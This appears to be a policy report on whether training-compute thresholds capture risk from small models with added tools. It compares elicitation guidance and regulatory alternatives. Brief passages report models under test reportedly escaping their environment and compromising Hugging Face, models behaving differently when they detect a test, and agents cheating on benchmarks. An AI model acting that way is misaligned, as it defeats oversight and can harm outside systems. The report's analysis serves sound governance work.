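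The code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must suit the risk and allow for later improvements in capability, tests that underestimated the model, and safeguards that stop working. A developer could use the 10% rule or another margin that it can justify to the AI Office. This flexibility is sensible while the evidence is so thin, but it means two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same result and both claim to have followed the code.

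Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Company policies and elicitation guidance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy based on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, the policies call for stronger protection of the model's weights and restrictions on how people can use it.

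A commitment to evaluate a model is not enough on its own, because the result depends on the settings in the table above. METR has also published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer that draws mainly on the EU code. The draft gives companies a more detailed starting point, though METR doesn't necessarily consider it ideal.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers may give a model a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet, place it in an agent scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another's work. Their checklist calls for a suitable baseline and a pilot study, and they record failed experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them.

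UK AISI also fits the test to particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to compute. A single score for the model with all its tools would hide these differences. For example, a chemist with no programming experience may spot a bad answer but be unable to build a scaffold, while a skilled programmer may be able to build an elaborate agent but miss errors in its laboratory plan.

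Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers try 50 prompts and report the best score, part of that score will be luck. The International Network advises evaluators to divide the tasks into three separate groups:

1. Use two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves.
2. Use about 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and settings.
3. Keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result, and don't look at them before then.

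This protection makes the final score less precise. Of 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 3 to explore, 72 to tune and 25 for the final test. With a true success rate of 50% and one attempt per task, the standard error of the final score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 points in each direction, enough to hide the effect of many tools. The percentages are rules of thumb in the guidance, and an evaluator with thousands of tasks can keep far more for the final test.

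The International Network's guidance is also relevant to the dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize over harnesses. Evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the settings that suit it, even if another model needs different ones.

Many of the guidance's recommendations apply to agent tests, but it doesn't cover these tests in detail, so international guidance is least developed for the tests in which tools matter most. For scaffold design and isolation from outside systems, it refers evaluators to other work, including METR's example protocol for agents and the draft American guidance NIST AI 800-2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for comments on that draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices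 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies disclosed about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records that Anthropic used flexible token limits in cyber tests and reported some results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as pass@5, which counts a task as passed if at least one of five attempts succeeds. These details help a reader judge whether the test simulates a patient attacker or a casual user.

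Descriptions of ordinary benchmarks are sometimes fuller. For example, an outsider could roughly reproduce Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, but could only guess how DeepSeek tested V4 Pro. A useful disclosure would describe every dangerous-capability test in as much detail as Anthropic gave for that benchmark, and include the score without tools. The difference between the scores with and without tools would show how much the assessment depends on the tools, and so how much a better scaffold might change it. For tests that a model can't attempt without tools, the developer could report the score with a simple scaffold instead.

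### SaferAI's forecast

If enhancements improved at a known rate, a developer could calculate how large a buffer it needs until the next test. Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate this rate for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment. They were especially interested in models with open or stolen weights, because people can keep enhancing these for years and the developer can't take the weights back.

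They began with published compute-equivalent gains up to October 2023, many of them from Davidson and colleagues, and made three adjustments.

To estimate the gain on an average task, they reduced gains that apply only to some kinds of task. For example, they put WebGPT's gain at 20 for question answering but at 8 for an average task, because they judged that it helps with about two-fifths of the task types they considered important.

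**Within a category.** They discounted each new enhancement according to how much it overlaps with earlier ones. RETRO's retrieval has a gain of 2 on an average task, but they thought it would add little to WebGPT's browser, so they raised the 2 to the power 0.2. Toolformer's gain of 7 got the power 0.3. The total for tools is therefore:

8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

**Across categories.** They sorted the five category totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

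total gain = C₁ × C₂^0.6 × C₃^0.36 × C₄^0.216 × C₅^0.13

By October 2023 the totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for methods of choosing between answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Applying the formula to these totals gives a total gain of about 46,000, while multiplying them without any discount would give about 860 million.

A line through the estimates for different dates rises about tenfold per year, meaning that a year's new enhancements improved a fixed model about as much as ten times the training compute would have.

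The result depends heavily on the constant 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. When they tried other values that seemed defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, the yearly rate ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude. With the same values, the total gain in October 2023 ranges from about 1,200 to 2.4 million, instead of 46,000 (arithmetic).

A buffer has to cover the whole period until someone can retest or withdraw the model. By arithmetic, these rates imply the following buffers, in multiples of training compute.

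| Period to cover | 0.6 orders of magnitude a year | 1 a year | 1.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, the EU code's usual interval for its most capable models | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Two years | 16 | 100 | 1,600 |

For a closed model that its developer retests every six months, even the fastest rate implies a sixfold buffer. The range for two years is so wide that it can hardly guide a decision about publishing weights, but it suggests that open weights need a much larger buffer. At the middle rate, Heim and Koessler's suggested margin of one order of magnitude would cover about a year, and the 77-fold margin implied by the 10% rule on HumanEval would cover a little under two years.

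Lifland and colleagues warn that their write-up contains "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work" and ask readers not to take the yearly rate too seriously. The average task is poorly defined. Newer enhancements also tended to use more inference compute, which accounts for part of the trend. On the other hand, they left out enhancements whose gain they couldn't measure. They guessed that these errors would roughly cancel.

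The trend may also stop. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2, a small model from 2019, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. If each model has such a limit, a buffer that grows tenfold every year will eventually be far too large.

They recommend testing combinations of enhancements on a fixed model and measuring performance on dangerous tasks directly, without converting it into compute. The HumanEval results for GPT-3.5 are a small example of how one model's scores change with different enhancements. If evaluators kept a similar record for dangerous-capability tests by rerunning an old model each year with the newest scaffolds, they could express the buffer in percentage points and wouldn't need the yearly rate. UK AISI also sees elicitation experiments as a possible way to forecast later models' capabilities.

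### Can anyone test every tool?

Testers can't try every combination of tools, documents and scaffolds, but they only have to cover the ones that matter for a particular kind of harm. In a cyber test, for example, a command line, a debugger and public vulnerability reports probably account for much of what an attacker would add, and testers can safely leave out a translation tool. The EU code takes this approach by tying elicitation to misuse scenarios and expected uses.

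The weakness is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. If nobody imagines that a model could be dangerous when connected to a cloud laboratory, for example, evaluators won't test it with that connection. The code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and abilities, and this may catch some of what the list leaves out.

Customers and attackers will also add tools that didn't exist at the time of the test, and the buffer is one way to allow for this. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a smaller buffer and less exhaustive testing if it monitors how people use the model and can respond. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can look for signs of a risky new scaffold in the requests it receives, then cut off access. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't respond this way, so it needs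 both more exhaustive testing and a larger buffer.

The EU code partly addresses this problem. Its possible reasons for updating a report include material changes in how people integrate a model into AI systems, and better evaluation methods. A new public scaffold that greatly improves a model could count as either. But the developer has to notice the scaffold, and attackers have no reason to publish the ones they build.

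### How much would thorough tests cost?

The 10% rule requires many runs. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes. The evaluator needs 29 attempts per task to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 1,450 runs for 50 tasks.

Suppose each run of the 70-billion-parameter model uses 3 million tokens. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the whole test takes:

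2 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^6) × 1,450 ≈ 6.1 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the model. The real figure would be higher, because the rule leaves out most of the attention computation and testers would also need runs for tuning and debugging. Even ten times as much would be only a thousandth of the training compute.

Skilled labour is probably the larger cost. People have to build realistic tasks, keep the tools working, read transcripts and judge whether a laboratory plan would succeed. An outside evaluator with a small budget may find this much harder to afford than a developer does. The International Network suggests small trial runs before a full test, but says whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice is still an open question.

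The EU code lets developers run lighter tests during development and reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A model also needs no new outside evaluation if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on suitable benchmarks and has no other differences that could foreseeably make it riskier. Tool access is one such difference, so a developer can't rely on benchmark scores alone if the new model can use tools to do things the reference model couldn't.

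### Live tools and real systems

Tests with live tools can cause harm. In 2026, OpenAI models under test reportedly escaped their testing environment and compromised the platform Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Live internet access can also distort the results, because a model may find a benchmark's answers online. The International Network recommends switching off internet access wherever it isn't essential and carefully isolating the test environment. CAISI suggests that evaluators read transcripts for signs of cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and agree on standard rules for what agents may do in each benchmark.

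A recorded copy of part of the web is safer than the live web and lets other evaluators repeat the test with the same pages. But a model that runs an unusual search may find nothing, even if the live web has a useful answer. The model also can't place an order or receive a reply unless the tester builds a simulated shop or mailbox. A crude simulation may make it obvious to the model that it is being tested, and the International Network warns that models may then behave differently.

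A live test may overestimate a model's capability if the model finds the answer key, while an isolated test may underestimate it if a task requires a page that nobody recorded. A tester can reduce the underestimation by allowing supervised live access only for tasks that depend on it, while running most tasks in isolation. If live access is too dangerous, the isolated score is a weaker lower bound and a larger buffer is needed.

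### Models that no rule selects

Better tests correct estimates of capability only for the models that somebody tests. The EU code's testing provisions don't cover the 70-billion-parameter model unless the Commission designates it.

Government evaluators can examine models that no law selects, but they have to choose which models to test. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general capabilities. That is a reasonable use of limited staff if new dangers appear first in the strongest models. But a smaller model with an unusually good set of tools could then go untested by both its developer and the government, even if both have good testing methods.

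## What could replace or supplement a training-compute trigger?

A regulator who wants to cover small models with strong tools could lower the compute threshold, or base legal duties on test results, the developer's spending or a deployed system's permissions. A lower compute threshold would include many harmless models, test results are available only for models that someone has chosen to test, and a spending threshold would leave out small firms. No published proposal avoids all of these problems.

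### Dividing the threshold by five

The simplest correction is to assume a gain from tools and lower the threshold by the same factor. With a fivefold gain, the European threshold falls from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Californian one from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would then exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

A smaller model could still escape both. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would need about a 14-fold gain from tools to match a model without tools trained with 10^25 FLOP. Gains from tools range from nothing to more than 20-fold, depending on the task. A regulator who assumed a 20-fold gain would lower the European threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cover the 8-billion-parameter model but also many others that no tool makes dangerous.

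The forecast by Kumar and Manning in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* doesn't cover thresholds below 10^25 FLOP, but its medians for the end of 2028 allow a rough extrapolation. They put 27 models above 10^27, 81 above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 (with a 90% interval of 103 to 306), so the last tenfold reduction doubles the count. If the next one did the same, a threshold of 2 × 10^24 would cover:

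165 × 2^0.7 ≈ 270 models

The increase from one step to the next is shrinking, so 230 may be a better guess. But the forecast relies on a database of notable models, which omits smaller models more often than larger ones. Either way, dividing the threshold by five might add 65 to 105 models to a list that will be long without them.

The newcomers would also have less money. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler used, training with 2 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. More universities and small companies could afford that, but they would find it harder to pay the skilled people needed for a good evaluation.

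A lower threshold would soon be out of date as well. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, developers would gain another factor of five in about 21 months without using any tools. The article therefore recommends that any threshold come with a procedure for updating it.

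Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. A threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, so regulators could plan their staffing around that number. But the threshold would rise as the largest companies spent more, and the 70-billion-parameter model would fall further below it each year, whatever tools people gave it. This makes the design a poor choice for a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger, though it suits one who cares how models rank against each other.

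### Corrections for particular techniques

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and adding a lower one, for example 10^24, for models that developers have trained further to benefit from a lot of inference compute. The 70-billion-parameter model would be covered only if its developer had turned it into a reasoning model. This has an advantage over dividing the threshold by five because it leaves ordinary models of the same size exempt.

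Ord himself objects that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer bright lines. Somebody would have to decide how much further training counts. The rule also wouldn't cover a model that gains its abilities from a datastore or an interpreter, unless the model had received the same kind of training. If a customer did the training, the law would need to say whether the customer or the original developer had crossed the lower threshold.

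In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos propose separate corrections for four techniques:

- **Fine-tuning.** The United States should count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They found a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, from 14.4% upwards.
- **Reuse.** When a new model learns from an existing one, regulators should allow for a saving of up to about ten times.
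- **Expansion.** When a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, regulators should allow for a saving of 20–76%.
- **Inference.** Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal usually saves a factor of about 100 in training compute.

To correct for a saving s, a regulator would divide the compute actually used by 1 − s. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had made it by expansion, the corrected total would be 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP with a 20% saving, which is below the European threshold, and 2.6 × 10^25 with a 76% saving, which is above it. The developer's duties would then depend on which saving the regulator assumed.

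A more basic problem with the inference correction is that a developer knows how it trained a model, but the amount of inference compute depends on the user and the question. Ord points out that today's thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that counted inference would regulate particular uses of them. The same model could exceed the threshold when solving a hard mathematics problem for one customer and fall below it when translating a letter for another.

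None of the four corrections covers tools. Pistillo and Villalobos leave scaffolds to later research and say their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A correction for tools would be even harder because the developer may not know which tools customers will attach.

### A treaty with three limits

MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP in order to halt the development of superintelligence. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would also require declaration, approval and oversight for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

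Nobody could train the 70-billion-parameter model under this agreement. The 8-billion-parameter model would be legal with approval, and its developer could then train it on about 2 trillion more tokens before reaching the post-training limit. Toolformer's fine-tuning used roughly 260 million tokens, so the limit would hardly restrict training models to use tools. It would restrict the long reinforcement learning runs that developers now use to improve reasoning.

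Such low limits leave a wide margin for later gains. If tools and inference together were worth a factor of 100, a model just below the 10^24 FLOP limit would perform only like a bare model trained with 10^26 FLOP. But governments would have to stop or supervise a large part of current AI research. At least 54 notable models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, according to the data behind *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and supervision would begin at 10^22 FLOP.

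### A test result as the trigger

A rule could ignore compute and apply to any model that reaches a given level of capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to direct CAISI to write and update a definition of frontier models based on capabilities relevant to the risks. It argues that legal definitions may otherwise diverge. A capability trigger could cover a small model with strong tools, if the test includes the tools, and would exempt a large but harmless model.

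A draft of California's SB 1047 included a rule of this kind. It covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. But Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 at the end of that year, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that apparently didn't exist. The legislature dropped the wording from the final version of the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

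With a capability trigger, someone also has to decide which models to test before knowing how capable they are. Caputo (2025) asks which models regulators would test, and with what resources, if there were no cutoff. If every developer had to prove that its model was below the capability threshold, even a student project would need an evaluation. If developers decided for themselves whether to test, those with the most to lose from a high score could choose not to.

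Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also object that a trigger that requires proof of danger comes too late. They think much of the value of regulation lies in gathering evidence before a model is clearly dangerous. Dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which properties should cause alarm.

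A low compute threshold combined with a short screening test could reduce the first problem. Suppose 250 models exceed 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and 10 of them would be dangerous with good tools. If the screening test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, 9 + 24 = 33 models go to a full evaluation instead of 250, and one dangerous model is missed. The screening test would need its own search engine, interpreter and scaffold, or it would tend to miss models that are dangerous only with tools.

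Developers would still know in advance whether the rule covered them, but models below the lower threshold would stay outside it.

### The developer's spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their rules would apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, reached a set amount. American regulators already treat banks and insurers in a similar way, because risky financial products change faster than rules for each product could be updated.

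The proposal to regulate AI developers as companies responds to a weakness that a lower compute threshold doesn't fix. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and programming, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that covers OpenAI as a company would automatically cover o1-mini. It would also cover products that combine several models, and activities that involve no finished model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by employees.

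Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid arguments about what training compute includes. They ask, for example, whether a developer should count the same work twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and what "training" would mean for a model that keeps learning while people use it. American states could answer differently, so a developer could have duties for a model in only some of them. A trigger based on spending raises its own questions, such as whether a search company's work on advertising counts as AI research, but companies already keep audited accounts.

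The firms that would have to comply can afford to. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. A self-regulatory organisation, whose members help write the rules that bind them, could supervise so small a group. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch has been actively considering one. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and a government agency and the federal courts would hear appeals. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that its rules would stifle development.

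The weakness of a spending trigger for tools is that it misses small companies. The forty-person firm from the earlier example spent little on its three additions, so it would have no duties. The company that trained the model would have duties if it spent enough, and these could include considering how others might extend its models. If the weights came from a university or a small laboratory, neither party would be covered.

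A spending trigger works best if dangerous systems keep coming from the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim it should be the only form of AI regulation.

### The deployed system as the trigger

Duties could instead depend on what a finished system can do in the world. A rule might apply to any system that runs code, spends money, operates laboratory equipment or works for hours without supervision. The test would be the tools and permissions around the weights, and Ansari argues that an agent's capability depends on its scaffold as much as on its model. The forty-person company would know at once whether its product had one of the listed permissions, without knowing how many operations went into training the model.

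But permissions alone are a crude guide to danger. An assistant that runs Python to add up expense claims has the same permission as one that searches for software vulnerabilities, so a list that included code execution would cover many ordinary products. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that rules based on use can burden development indirectly, because the cost of complying discourages customers from adopting AI at all.

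Some dangerous systems would also fall outside the list. A model with permission only to read and write text can still use a specialist datastore to give advice on a harmful procedure. A regulator could add sensitive datastores to the list, but would then have to define which datastores count as sensitive.

The trigger becomes more selective if it requires both a permission and a measured ability. For example, permission to execute code could trigger duties only if the system's underlying model has scored above a set level on a cyber test with tools. Someone would still have to run that test, and it would be better for the developer to run it once than for thousands of customers to repeat it. Permissions also change easily. A company can give an agent access to a bank account in a few minutes, so a yearly inspection would be a poor guide to what the agent can do today.

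### Duties for whoever runs the model

Other proposals have no single trigger and attach duties to running a model. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy lists twenty such mechanisms in three groups.

| Kind | Number | What they do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | Record how people use a model | Token counts, account identity, the region that served a request |
| Verification | 7 | Provide evidence that the records are true | Signed tool calls, logs of retrieved documents, evaluation reports |
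| Enforcement | 7 | Limit what a system can do | Access licences, output filters, action permissions, isolated environments for tools, off-switches |

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as having a commercial technical basis, meaning at least one major provider already sells or operates the underlying product. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Two more could be ready in two or three years, two need further research and one is speculative. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

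If a company rents its model from a cloud provider, the provider can record which tools the model calls and block dangerous calls. A regulator could require much of this fairly soon, and as easily for a small model as for a large one. Providers would bear most of the cost, although many already keep such records for billing and to prevent abuse.

Ansari rates how effective the safeguards are separately from whether a product exists. The ratings cover four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model), each at three levels of skill and resources. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one.

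Among the mechanisms closest to tools, signed tool calls are adequate in five of the twelve combinations. They let a provider confirm that nobody has altered a request. Action permissions and isolated environments are each adequate in two. Logs of retrieved documents are adequate in none, partly because the model writes its own citations and nobody verifies them independently.

Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms as inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, three as partly effective and none as adequate. Nearly all of them rely on a cooperative provider, but a state can run models on its own computers. Duties at the point of use are therefore a reasonable answer to ordinary misuse of hosted models, but they can't replace agreements between governments or controls on hardware.

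Privacy is the other serious objection. Unlike a record of a training run, which concerns a company's computers, a record of prompts and retrieved documents shows what individuals ask and read. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and says its legality is unsettled and varies between countries. Recording only the number of tool calls, not their contents, would intrude less but reveal less about what the tools were used for.

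Countries without frontier developers can still set rules for deployment. Most countries are in this position, so Ansari argues that deployment is the only stage at which much of the world has any effective influence.

### Who should answer for an added tool?

When a developer sells a model with its own search engine and interpreter, the developer is fairly clearly responsible, because it chose the tools, can test the model with them and can switch them off. Responsibility is harder to assign when the forty-person company adds its collection of chemistry papers. The original developer may not know that the collection exists, and the company may know little about the model and have nobody who can judge whether a synthesis is dangerous.

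SB 1047 would have regulated some of these combinations by classing a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "covered model derivative". Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The derivative category applied only where the original model was already covered, so it would have missed the 70-billion-parameter model.

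Making the original developer responsible for every later addition would encourage careful testing and clear limits on use. But the developer can't control a datastore it doesn't know about, and might respond by refusing to let small customers connect anything. Regulating every downstream developer would place the duty on the companies that decide what to add, but regulators would have to supervise thousands of them. Ansari summarises a 2025 paper by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, which favours starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers before regulating downstream developers directly.

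It would be sensible to divide responsibility for testing according to what each company knows and controls. The original developer would publish which kinds of tools it had tested and which it had not. A company that added only tools of the tested kinds could rely on the developer's results. If it added something materially different, such as control of laboratory equipment, it would have to test that addition or ask the developer to do it. This would first require giving the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model a duty to test.

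This division works poorly for individual users, because someone who uploads ten papers to a chatbot can't be expected to commission an evaluation. The host is more practical to regulate, since it can at least see the upload and the tool calls. The user remains responsible for deliberate misuse under ordinary criminal law.

### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing the weights removes the host from this arrangement. Ansari notes that a model on a private machine with no network supervisor has no shared system for monitoring it. The developer can't withdraw published weights, so a duty on the developer can affect the outcome only before publication. This is an argument for a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones. Such a rule would heavily burden universities and small laboratories, which often publish their weights so that others can check and build on their work.

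Ord expects the growth of inference compute to make open weights less important. If a model needs a lot of computation for every answer, each user has to pay for it, and a thief or an attacker gains less from having the weights. That argument is much weaker for tools, because a calculator or a document search adds so little computation that a person with a modest budget can still benefit from it. The computers needed to run large models remain an obstacle, and Ansari sees controls on hardware as the remaining option when no provider is involved.

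A company that offers an open model through its own servers is a host and can carry the same duties as any other host. Rules at the point of use would therefore cover hosted copies of a model but not private ones.

### The proposals compared

The table applies each proposal to the 70-billion-parameter model after the forty-person company has added its three tools.

| Proposal | What starts the duty | Who bears it | Would it reach this model? | Main cost or weakness |
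|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold divided by 5 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP in Europe, 2 × 10^25 in California | Original developer | Yes in Europe, no in California | Perhaps 65 to 105 more models by the end of 2028 |
| Threshold tied to the largest run | Training compute within a factor of ten of the record | Developers of the largest models | No | Ignores a fixed level of danger |
| Second, lower threshold | 10^24 FLOP and training for heavy inference | Original developer | Only if it had that training | Disputes about which training counts |
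| Corrections by technique | Training compute adjusted for four techniques | Original developer | Not because of its tools | Wide ranges, and inference varies with use |
| Treaty limits | 10^22 FLOP for supervision, 10^24 for prohibition | Anyone who trains a model | Yes, by prohibiting its training | Halts or supervises much of current research |
| Capability test | A score reached with tools | Original developer or a public tester | Yes, if someone selects it for testing | Needs a way to choose which models to test |
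| Developer's spending | Yearly spending on AI research or compute | Large companies | Only if its original developer spends enough | Leaves out small firms |
| System permissions | What the product may do | The company that deploys it | Yes, if the list includes running code | Covers many harmless products |
| Duties at the point of use | Running a model for others | Hosts and platforms | Yes for hosted copies, no for private ones | Privacy, and little effect on states |
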